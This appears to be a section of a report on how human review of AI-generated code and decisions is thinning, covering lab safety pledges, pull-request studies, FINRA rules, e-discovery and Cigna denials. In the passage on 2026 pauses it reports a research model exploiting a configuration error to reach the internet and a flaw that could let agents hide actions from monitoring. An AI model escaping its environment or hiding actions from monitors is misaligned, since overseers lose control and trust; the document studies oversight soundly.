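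*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual accounts including that of Kulveit and colleagues, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. AI companies did interrupt their own work in 2026, but only briefly.

### Pressure and retreat at Amazon

Some of the pressure to review less comes from inside firms, as at the company whose technical chief ordered a doubling of output. Managers may also act on what they expect rivals to do. Lukasz Olejnik, a security consultant, told Fortune that the choice was between "going to obsolescence due to not using AI" and ruining a business by deploying it badly (Rogelberg 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). He recommended a middle ground, but he also said that everybody will deploy AI and nobody can stop it. A firm that believes this will behave like the firms in the first table even if its rivals are being careful.

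Amazon had strong reasons to rely on AI when it experienced a series of outages. It cut 16,000 jobs in January 2026 and planned $200 billion of capital spending for the year, up from $131 billion in 2025, as it continued to invest heavily in AI. In early March, more than 22,000 users reported problems with its website and app, which Amazon blamed on "a software code deployment".

Amazon's next steps are disputed. The Financial Times obtained internal documents that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", linked among other things to "Gen-AI assisted changes". According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve all their AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune that it had no such requirement, that only one incident was related to AI, and that none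 involved AI-written code. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* also reports Amazon's denial that faulty AI code was the root cause.

If the Financial Times is right, Amazon increased human review when thinner checking seemed to be hurting it, as the second table predicts. The conditions for this were close to ideal, because the failures were immediate and public and cost Amazon sales. The case offers little evidence about firms whose mistakes harm other people. The change may also have been temporary, since Legal Insurrection's *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents* (2026) describes a 90-day reset, though Legal Insurrection is a weak source for Amazon's internal rules. Senior approval is also hard to sustain, because it takes time from the people best able to catch serious faults.

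### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI developers' safety pledges cover training and releasing models, not reading individual outputs. But they provide an unusually well-documented case of a company deciding whether to keep a burdensome check that its rivals might skip.

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that unconditional pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would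 set the pace". Anthropic would then be like the firm in the game that keeps full review while its rival cuts back. Anthropic admits that this had not yet happened, but it considered the situation likely and was preparing for it.

Under its new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors and concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Some press accounts nevertheless suggested that the company had given up pausing altogether. Firstpost, for instance, reported that Anthropic would no longer abide by its commitment to pause, and quoted the company's reference to "heightened competition".

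| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their safeguards |
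| A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

This resembles the strategy of reviewing as long as the other firm does, and it has the same weakness. Anthropic needs strong evidence about what its competitors are doing, and one careless competitor is enough to release it from the second promise.

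In a post about the new version, Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to competition, but also to tests that could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, slow government action, and safeguards that a single company might be unable to build. The post also contains evidence for the race to the top, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of Anthropic's first version. Companies do seem to copy one another's safeguards, at least while the safeguards are affordable. Anthropic says it could meet its earlier standards at reasonable cost but doubts it can do the same for the stricter ones.

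Under the policy, Anthropic also plans an "eyes on everything" system for models that could automate AI research. The system would log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for problems. Anthropic does not promise that people will read everything.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused profitable work, which is the best evidence against a simple race to the bottom. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and Anthropic reported that it had paused some of its riskier training environments. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI later said this pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major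 safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards. OpenAI gave no figure for the cost.

OpenAI's September pause was a short response to an incident. The company resumed training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it barred internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. These are sensible containment and automated testing measures, but the article mentions no increase in the share of agents' actions that people examine. Later in October, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every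 vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Anthropic's steps in November are better evidence of lasting restraint. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Amodei described the training delay as proactive and not a reaction to a specific security incident. That is probably fair, but the delay followed months of incidents across the industry, and it will put Anthropic at much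 less of a disadvantage if its rivals slow down too.

Both companies are trying to bring that about. On the day Anthropic announced its pause, OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and for a requirement that developers show adequate safeguards before each step up. Amodei proposed legislation that would include outside testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. A company that expected to benefit from its own restraint would have less need to bind its competitors, so these proposals suggest that both companies think their situation resembles the first table and want to move everyone to the second. Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic's part in this, arguing that by racing toward superintelligence to set a good example, the company induces others to race as well.

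By October, Anthropic was planning a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Its existing promise to delay applies only while it believes it has a significant lead, so if a rival caught up, the promise could lapse without anyone breaking a rule.

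## What has happened to code review since 2024

Software is the easiest place to test the forecast because services such as GitHub record every pull request, including who reviewed it and what they wrote. These records are a fairly good guide to what share of changes get reviewed, although they miss anyone who read a change without leaving a trace. It is harder to tell from them how closely reviewers read the code, because many approvals have no comments.

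### A company that set out to double its output

The most detailed evidence comes from He and colleagues, who studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company set no spending limits on AI coding tools. It gave the researchers its pull requests and tool logs from January 2024 to April 2026 but took no part in the analysis. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

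Developers who adopted AI early were already far more productive than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated the effect of AI. The researchers instead used a difference-in-differences design. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after that person started using AI, then removed the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a rise of 30%, while those colleagues' output rises by 10%, the estimated effect of AI is a rise of about 18% (1.3 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 1.18). The design assumes that adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Adopters' output was flat in the months before they started using AI, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

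The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The announcement itself changed little. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use, which would explain only part of the doubling. Some other statistical methods give a smaller effect, and one gives no statistically significant effect.

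The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests developers were not gaming the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The researchers could not measure how much the additional code accomplished.

Across the company, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. Pull requests also got longer, so there may have been about 3.5 times as many lines per reviewer, if the median length is a fair guide.

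The forecast's claim that output will outgrow review capacity was therefore true of this company. But the researchers treat their estimates of the gain from AI as an upper bound rather than an industry average, because the company was enthusiastic about AI, spent freely on it and had many new codebases. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. AI tools are now common elsewhere. He and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Google, which sells such tools, that put adoption among developers at 90%, and a 2026 survey by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow in which over 70% reported daily use. But these figures don't measure how much other companies' output has grown.

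### How the company's review changed

The company reviewed a smaller share of its pull requests with people and a much larger share with AI:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only silent approval from people | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

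People did more reviewing than before, even though the percentage fell. Because volume tripled, 21% of the later total is about 1.7 times as many pull requests as 39% of the earlier total. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each person commented only slightly more. This matches another finding by the researchers, that the median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout. The median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled.

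Each person commented about as much as before, and most of the extra pull requests were silently approved or left to AI. Silent approvals stayed at about half of all pull requests but rose from 56% to about 70% of those that people reviewed. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, and because total volume also grew, their number increased about ninefold.

Reviewers were no more lenient with AI-written code than with other code. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those the company labeled as AI-authored were just as likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. By the end of the period, about 90% of pull requests had the label, so the company could not have kept up just by reading AI-written code less closely than the rest.

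In 2025, the slowest 10% of the company's merged pull requests took longer and longer, with the cutoff for that group peaking near 66 hours from first commit to merge. The cutoff then fell because fewer pull requests received written human comments. For those that did, it peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. Late in the period, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

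The forecast predicts this response, but the researchers had no similar company for comparison, so they can't show what caused the company-wide changes in review. The company might have handed some review to AI even if volume had stayed the same, because AI reviewers had improved.

### Open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in public projects. Their sample covers 2,135 codebases from 224 organizations that do prominent AI work, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests in each quarter studied. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks.

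Some AI tools leave traces in pull requests, such as a line in the commit message. By spring 2026, 17% of the pull requests studied had such traces. The true share involving AI is higher, because many tools leave no trace.

The researchers separated out 42 "fleet" accounts, which merged 300 or more pull requests in at least one quarter studied. The quarterly figures below combine the researchers' monthly figures.

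| Pull requests from | Reviewed, Jan–Mar 2024 | Reviewed, Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Other accounts, no AI detected | 77% | 79% |
| Other accounts, AI detected | none detected | 70% |
| Bulk accounts | 49% | 22% |
| All merged pull requests | 76% | 69% |

Without the bulk accounts, coverage was 77% in both periods. Almost all of the overall decline therefore comes from bulk accounts, which grew from 5% of merged pull requests to 15% while their review rate fell. Bodkin and colleagues define these accounts by volume alone, so the group may include older automation as well as AI agents.

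Part of the decline also comes from a change in which projects are in the sample. In the 332 projects that were active in every quarter, the bulk accounts' review rate was typically about 40%. Overall coverage in those projects rose slightly, from 76% to 78%, even though merged pull requests rose by about half. The company that He and colleagues studied did not keep up its coverage as output grew, but its output grew much more.

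Reviewers examined a smaller share of pull requests with detected AI use than of those without, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But weighting projects by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests removes the gap. With that weighting, the review rate in June 2026 was about 78% for both kinds. This suggests that the gap comes from a few projects that merge a lot of AI-written code with little review, rather than from a general habit of reviewing such code less.

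The depth of code review may have fallen more than its coverage. In early 2024, reviewers left about four inline comments per thousand lines on reviewed pull requests from ordinary accounts. By June 2026, the rate was 36% of that level for pull requests with detected AI use and 46% for the others.

Most of this drop in comments per line comes from longer changes, and the rest from fewer comments per pull request. The average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 lines to about 770 with detected AI use and 600 without. Judging by the monthly figures, comments per reviewed pull request fell by about a quarter, from 1.45 to 1.1. The drop is consistent with shallower review but doesn't prove it. Some of the additional lines may need little reading, since the count includes automatically generated files, and AI reviewers may have pointed out problems before any person needed to.

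### Pull requests that agents submit themselves

Several researchers have studied only the pull requests that coding agents submit, using a public collection called AIDev. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), AIDev contains 932,791 agent-submitted pull requests, with detailed review records for a subset of 33,596 from 2,807 reasonably popular projects. OpenAI's Codex wrote 65% of the subset, so results may reflect Codex more than agents in general.

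*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), by Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, found no recorded review of any kind for 61% of the pull requests in this subset. AI agents alone reviewed 23%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%. People may still have read some of the other 84%, because maintainers can read a change without commenting. The subset also isn't limited to accepted changes, and a project may reject or abandon a bad proposal without reviewing it.

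Agarwal and colleagues studied a different sample, limited to merged pull requests, and found a trend opposite to the forecast. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests by agents had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for pull requests by people, about 14%. The researchers interpret this to mean that developers were at first willing to merge agents' work unchecked and then began to review it much as they review one another's.

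However, the same researchers warn that such results can reverse with reasonable changes in method. In 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. GitHub's approval rules for Copilot take the stricter view and count the developer as the author. This makes sense for catching misunderstandings, since a developer who wrote a vague request may not notice that the agent misread it.

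Review coverage can rise even as each review becomes less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers of agents' pull requests across 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the effort they put into inline comments fell by 22%. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller, and approval of human-written pull requests fell in the same projects over the same period. The paper interprets this as habituation, in which reviewers approve by reflex under a growing workload.

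*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found that reviewers approve more of agents' work as they gain experience, even after controlling for the date and the size of the change. But it did not find the lower-effort comments that its habituation hypothesis predicted. Approvals may instead rise because developers who have worked with an agent for months learn which tasks it does well and how to describe them, and so receive better work. Approval rates alone can't distinguish habituation from well-earned trust. Researchers would also need to know how many faults the experienced reviewers missed.

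Some evidence suggests that reviewers put more effort into AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. He et al. found no such difference at their company. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful or that the code needed more correction.

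### What reviewers say about the work

Developers' accounts suggest that the nature of code review has changed, as well as the amount. In a July and August 2026 survey, Newman and colleagues asked experienced developers to compare their reviewing with what it was like before AI-assisted coding. The table shows their answers, leaving out people who saw no change.

| Compared with before AI-assisted coding | Yes | The opposite |
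|---|---|---|
| My review has shifted toward design and intent | 71% | 14% |
| I more often receive changes that are too large | 60% | 13% |
| I find it harder to keep up with the volume | 56% | 22% |
| I more often review less thoroughly than I wanted to | 47% | 19% |
| Authors more often cannot explain their own change | 49% | 26% |
| Changes more often go in without a review I wanted to give | 19% | 14% |

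All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in the last row. Developers clearly report that their reviews have become shallower, but they don't clearly report that more changes skip review altogether. This fits the open-source figures better than it fits the company that He and colleagues studied.

The shift toward design and intent has two causes. Some interviewees said that AI tools now remove minor errors before a person looks, which leaves reviewers free to ask whether a change is well designed. Others had stopped reading closely because there was too much to read. One said, "I no longer had patience to sit and read line by line." When reviewers stop reading closely, there may be nobody checking the details. The survey can't show how many developers are in each situation.

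Reviewing design isn't necessarily quicker either. Developers said they put more effort than before into checking that a change solves the right problem. Authors now discuss design with reviewers less in advance, partly because an agent can write working code so quickly that it is easier to submit the code and discuss it during review. Some authors can't explain their change because they haven't read it, so the reviewer has to work out its purpose alone.

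Reviewers used to save time by reading less closely when a colleague had a record of good work. Now they often don't know how much of a change the colleague wrote or checked, and one interviewee said that every pull request needs the scrutiny an intern's work would get. Reviewers who still rely on a colleague's reputation may trust code that the colleague never examined.

AI review tools have not solved the problem of volume. Of the developers surveyed, 82% had used AI for review, and most of those who answered said it had improved the quality and speed of their work. But users had no less difficulty keeping up than non-users, and on one measure they had slightly more. The researchers suspect that overload leads people to adopt the tools, not that the tools cause overload. Among those who had used AI for review or seen its comments, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review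 was insufficient after relying on AI.

Teams also have ways to cope without hurrying. The two that developers most often named as the most helpful were having authors review their own work before submitting it and giving reviewers more explanation of the author's intent. Both move work from reviewers to authors. In addition, 34% of respondents were setting aside more time for review. The median respondent reviews for 6 to 10 hours a week, or 15–25% of a 40-hour week, which is more than Monperrus's estimate of 10–15%. The comparison is rough because the researchers recruited people who had recently commented on pull requests.

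The survey covers only one company, about 9% of the people invited answered it, and the answers are opinions about the past. The interviewees, chosen mostly for their heavy review load, were gloomier than the survey respondents. They complained of seeing the same mistakes again and again, while survey respondents were more likely to say that repeated mistakes had become less common than more common. Heavy reviewers may be noticing a shortage of capacity before their colleagues do.

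### Rules for and against human review

Few organizations have gone as far as StrongDM, which bans human review of its code. The OpenAI team that built an internal product with Codex made human review optional.

Statements by staff suggest that reading code is becoming less common at AI companies more broadly. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says that he "barely" looks at raw code anymore. They also cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who describes stages of AI adoption and places Anthropic at the third, in which automatic reviews check the code and people step in only for exceptions. Both accounts come from individuals at companies that sell coding agents, and neither includes figures on review coverage.

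OWASP and Debian take the opposite position. Newman and colleagues report that the reasons are security and the need for a person to take responsibility. By the break-even rule, their policies may differ from StrongDM's because a fault would cause a larger loss, rather than because of a disagreement about how good AI is. A serious fault in Debian's code would harm the many people who depend on it.

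An organization can enforce a rule that all code be reviewed much more easily than it can ensure the reviews are thorough. If the volume of code rises and the number of reviewers doesn't, a strict rule may produce approvals without comment instead of careful reviews. Banning human review at least makes it obvious that software has to catch the faults.

Some rules take a middle position and require a person's approval only for important changes. In the blog posts and discussions that Agarwal and colleagues analyzed, some developers say that such rules speed up routine changes, while requiring approval for everything causes delay. The researchers recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, set targets for review coverage and depth as well as for output, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. The company they studied had named a target for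 output but, as far as their account shows, none for review.

### Whether more faults get through

Another part of the forecast is that whatever replaces full review will catch fewer serious faults. The evidence from code review is weakest on this point and does not show a sudden decline in quality.

He et al. checked several signs of trouble at their company. The share of pull requests that developers merged drifted down from 91% to 85%, which they describe as essentially flat. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality in any case, because a lenient reviewer or an automatic approval will also let bad changes through.

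A better sign is how often developers revert a change, meaning they undo it after merging. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Reverts per developer grew by 1.4 times at April 2026 levels of AI use, but total pull requests per developer grew by 1.8 times.

The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written code soon after merging it. In the seven days after merging an AI-written pull request, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same codebase than after merging other pull requests, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. The difference between these two increases is small enough to be due to chance. Developers were apparently busier in general after merging AI-written code, rather than busier fixing mistakes in it.

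These measures would miss many serious faults. Someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change that caused it, and people who read less code may notice less. Security holes and code that is hard to maintain can take years to cause trouble, but the study covered only months of heavy AI use. A growing number of harmless changes also lowers the share that developers revert, even if the number of bad changes rises. Bug fixes per developer rose by 2.6 times, faster than pull requests as a whole. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they did not have the company's bug records.

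If the number of serious faults really did stay low, there are at least two possible explanations. Written human reviews may never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts, so the company lost little by doing fewer reviews. Or human reviews may have caught such faults, and the AI reviewers now catch them instead. Companies that copy this one without good AI reviewers would be safe only if the first explanation is right.

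Developers' impressions are less reassuring. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 40% said they now see subtly incorrect code more often, and 26% said less often. A hurried reviewer is likely to approve code that looks right and passes its tests. But reviewers noticed the faults they reported, so the answers show that more such code reaches review, not how much of it they approve.

A company could measure this directly by tracing each serious fault to the change that caused it and recording who or what had reviewed that change. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues for AI laboratories to do this. The company could then compare fault rates for changes with a written human review, a silent approval or only an AI review. Companies tend to send their riskiest changes to people, so the comparison would make human review look worse than it is.

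## Human review of AI documents and decisions

Outside software, few organizations publish records of who checked what, so the forecast is harder to test there. But two professions had more text than they could read long before generative AI, and their regulators and judges explained in writing why they gave up full review and what they wanted in exchange for it.

### Brokers' letters and email

Until 1998, US brokerage firms had to review all of their brokers' correspondence about buying or selling securities. Under the New York Stock Exchange's rules, firms also had to review incoming mail before the broker saw it. Email made this much harder, and in 1996 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) urged the industry's self-regulatory bodies to adapt. One of them, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), proposed in *Notice to Members 96-82* (1996) to let firms stop reviewing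 every item and use "reasonable sampling techniques, such as random spot-checking of e-mail logs."

The SEC approved the change, and it took effect in February 1998. Under the conditions in NASD's *Notice to Members 98-11* (1998), a firm that did not review everything before use had to write down its procedures, train its staff in them, keep records of the training and test whether people followed the rules. Supervisors still had to review some of each broker's correspondence, and the firm had to consider brokers' complaint histories. It could not use a broker's good training as a reason to cut that broker's reviews to a minimum. FINRA, which later absorbed NASD, still imposes the conditions on training, records and follow-up, according to Global Relay's *FINRA Rule 3110.06*.

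NASD kept full review for incoming paper mail, whose volume was not growing, and reduced coverage only where volume was growing. A year later, its *Notice to Members 99-03* (1999) made paper review cheaper as well by allowing trained staff who were not registered with NASD to read the mail.

The regulators made the change because of workload. Neither the 1996 proposal nor the 1998 notice estimates how much misconduct full review had caught or how much sampling would miss. The episode is therefore good evidence that regulators will give up full review when volume grows, but little evidence of how much misconduct goes undetected as a result.

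By 2007, many firms were searching email for suspicious words and phrases. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007) warns that a broker can defeat such a search by avoiding the words or sending an image, and that encrypted files pass through unread. The word "guarantee" in a standard disclaimer, meanwhile, can flag every message a firm sends. FINRA suggested combining word searches with random samples but set no minimum percentage. It also said that "merely opening" a message is not a sufficient review, a point few rules on human review spell out.

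In 2017, FINRA fined Raymond James $2 million because its review system had let millions of emails escape meaningful review over nine years. The firm had not added enough reviewers as email volume grew, and it had focused on reducing false alarms instead of checking whether the word list it used to flag emails caught misconduct. During that time, a broker fraudulently sold about $1 million of unregistered notes. AltsWire reports that at least 16 email threads contained evidence that could have exposed the sales if the branch manager had reviewed them. Raymond James neither admitted nor denied the charges. The manager might have missed the threads even if required to read every email, but the firm's system gave the manager little chance to see them.

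### FINRA's 2026 proposal

FINRA may relax one of the checks that remained after 1998. With some exceptions, a principal, meaning a qualified supervisor, has to approve each "retail communication" before a firm uses it. A retail communication is a written message, such as an advertisement, that goes to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. In July 2026, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposed letting firms decide which communications need approval in advance, based on factors such as the complexity of the product and the preparer's experience. The conditions, which closely resemble those of 1998, are written procedures, training, records and follow-up.

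AI is one of FINRA's two main reasons for considering a change to its present rule. FINRA says the "potential speed and volume" of AI-generated messages makes the rule harder to apply, and some firms told it that mandatory human approval does not fit with using AI to review messages. The other reason is social media, where FINRA has struggled to separate conversation, which is exempt, from fixed posts. FINRA took comments until September 11, 2026, and would need the SEC's approval to change the rule.

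The notice also contains a rare measure of how well full review works. Firms must send some retail communications to FINRA, and a principal has to approve each one first. FINRA's staff then check them all.

| Filings, 2023–2025 | Number | Broke FINRA's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sent after first use | 172,898 | 10% |
| Sent before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
| Of which from firms in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |

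So about 18,000 messages broke the rules even though a qualified person should have approved each one. The principals' catch rate is unknown because nobody counted the bad drafts they stopped, and some of the breaches may have been minor. Still, the figures show that many faults get through even when every item requires a signature, especially at new firms whose supervisors are still learning the rules.

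FINRA expects no "material loss" of investor protection from its proposal but offers no test of that claim. It could have compared messages with and without advance approval at firms that volunteered.

### Documents in a lawsuit

In US lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other during discovery. Lawyers traditionally read the files one by one. Software that ranks documents by likely relevance has replaced much of that reading, and the evidence for using it is better than the evidence for the brokers' case.

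*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) used data from a 2009 government-sponsored contest in which teams searched 836,165 documents for those that met a request, such as anything about shredding files. Law students and professional reviewers separately read samples, and a senior lawyer settled disputes over what was relevant. From these samples, Grossman and Cormack estimated how well the human reviewers would have done on the whole collection, and compared this with the results of two teams that used software. In the table, "found" is the share of relevant documents that a method identified, and "correct" is the share of the documents it identified that were relevant.

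| Request | People: found | People: correct | Software-assisted: found | Software-assisted: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 (law students) | 76% | 5% | 78% | 91% |
| 202 (law students) | 80% | 27% | 67% | 88% |
| 203 (professionals) | 25% | 13% | 87% | 69% |
| 204 (professionals) | 37% | 26% | 76% | 84% |
| 207 (professionals) | 79% | 89% | 76% | 91% |
| Average | 59% | 32% | 77% | 85% |

The software-assisted teams were much better at leaving out irrelevant documents. They also found more of the relevant ones on average, but that difference could be due to chance. People's results varied widely from one request to another. Some of their mistakes were plain oversights, such as marking an email that mentioned "shredding 'till 11am" as unrelated to shredding.

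The result should be discounted somewhat because Cormack worked on the University of Waterloo's entry, which supplied four of the five software-assisted results. The two teams were also chosen because they did well, so the study shows what good software-assisted review can achieve, not what a typical law firm would get. Still, according to CloudNine, a company that sells discovery software, the contest's 2011 overview concluded that several teams had found about as many relevant documents as the evaluation could reliably measure.

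Human reading was also a weaker standard than lawyers had assumed. Peck (2012), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, cites a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched 40,000 documents by keyword and other techniques. They believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents but had found only 20%.

### How a court approved unread documents

Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, wrote what appears to be the first court opinion to approve this kind of software. Five women had sued the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary MSL for sex discrimination, and MSL had about three million emails to search. At MSL's estimate of $5 per document, reading them all would have cost $15 million. The two sides agreed in principle to use the software but disagreed about how. Under the plan that Peck approved:

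1. Senior lawyers marked a random sample of 2,399 emails as relevant or irrelevant, along with results from keyword searches. The plaintiffs' keywords alone added 4,000 documents.
2. The software learned from these and gave every email a score from 0 to 100.
3. In seven further rounds, lawyers read at least 500 documents each time to see whether the software was still finding new relevant ones.
4. Lawyers then read a random sample of 2,399 emails that the software had rejected, to check that it had not missed anything important.

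These steps come to at least 12,300 documents, or 0.4% of the collection. Lawyers would then review the top-ranked documents before handing them over.

MSL wanted to review only the 40,000 top-ranked documents. Peck refused to set a cutoff before anyone had seen the results, and called the proposal a "pig in a poke". He was also ready to order more rounds of training if the software's results had not stabilized, and wrote that finding one highly relevant email in a sample of the rejected documents might require retraining it. MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document its lawyers read while training and testing the software, including the irrelevant ones. Peck cited this openness as one reason for approving the plan. He had already published an article in favor of the technology, but a district judge upheld his orders in April 2012, according to *District Court Judge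 Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding*.

Discovery is a favorable precedent for thinner review, but it applies to fewer AI tools than it may seem to. At Waterloo, people still read every document that the team submitted as relevant, and only the rejected documents went unread. When an office checks only a sample of its AI-drafted letters, it sends out letters that no one has read. In discovery, a senior lawyer can also decide whether an email is relevant and score the software against that judgment. Decisions about disability benefits are harder to score this way because the facts may be missing from the file.

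### Insurance denials signed in batches

Many US states require a health insurer's doctors to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes a system at the insurer Cigna that met this requirement mostly on paper. An algorithm flagged claims for tests and procedures that Cigna did not consider acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. Doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

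Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. If reading a file takes five minutes, reviewing them all would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for those two months. Rucker and colleagues found that one doctor rejected about 60,000 claims in a month. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said, as quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

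ProPublica said Cigna had called its reporting "biased and incomplete". Cigna said it built the system to pay for routine screenings faster, by automatically approving claims that had the right diagnosis codes. That is a reasonable use of software, because wrongly approving a screening costs the insurer a little money and harms nobody's health. But the reporting was about rejected claims, where a mistake leaves the patient with the bill. Former employees said Cigna knew that many patients would pay it instead of appealing.

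Members sued in California in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue. The judge relied on the wording of the members' insurance plans, which gave decisions about medical necessity to a medical director.

Modern AI had little to do with the Cigna case. The company had adopted the system more than a decade before the investigation, and the claims came from ordinary patients and clinics. Cigna could also have afforded to review more of them. The case shows that a company can keep a doctor's signature on every denial for years after doctors stop reviewing the claims, as long as the people who lose money rarely find out why.

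### Invented citations in court

When lawyers file fabricated citations, by contrast, someone usually checks them. The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 for filing opinions that ChatGPT had made up. Penalties have since grown. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), two law firms had to pay about $31,100 after submitting a brief in which roughly 9 of 27 citations were wrong and at least two cited cases did not exist. The retired judge overseeing the dispute wrote that he had found the brief persuasive until he looked the cases up.

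The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It had passed 500 cases worldwide by the end of 2025 and was growing quickly. Many of the cases involve people without lawyers. The database shows that the problem is common, but it includes only errors that a court noticed and wrote about, so it cannot be used to calculate what share of AI-assisted filings contain such errors.

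AI caused these faults, but there is little evidence that it did so by giving lawyers too much to read. Checking 27 citations takes an hour or two. The local counsel in the Lexos case had time to read the drafts but looked up none of the citations. More review capacity would not have helped much, but a rule that someone must open every cited case would have.

### Moderators at TikTok

Companies also replace reviewers with software. In August 2025, TikTok told staff in London that hundreds of jobs were at risk in its trust and safety team, which checks whether posts break the platform's rules. TikTok said that automated systems already took down more than 85% of the content it removed, and that it would move some of the remaining work to other offices and outside contractors.

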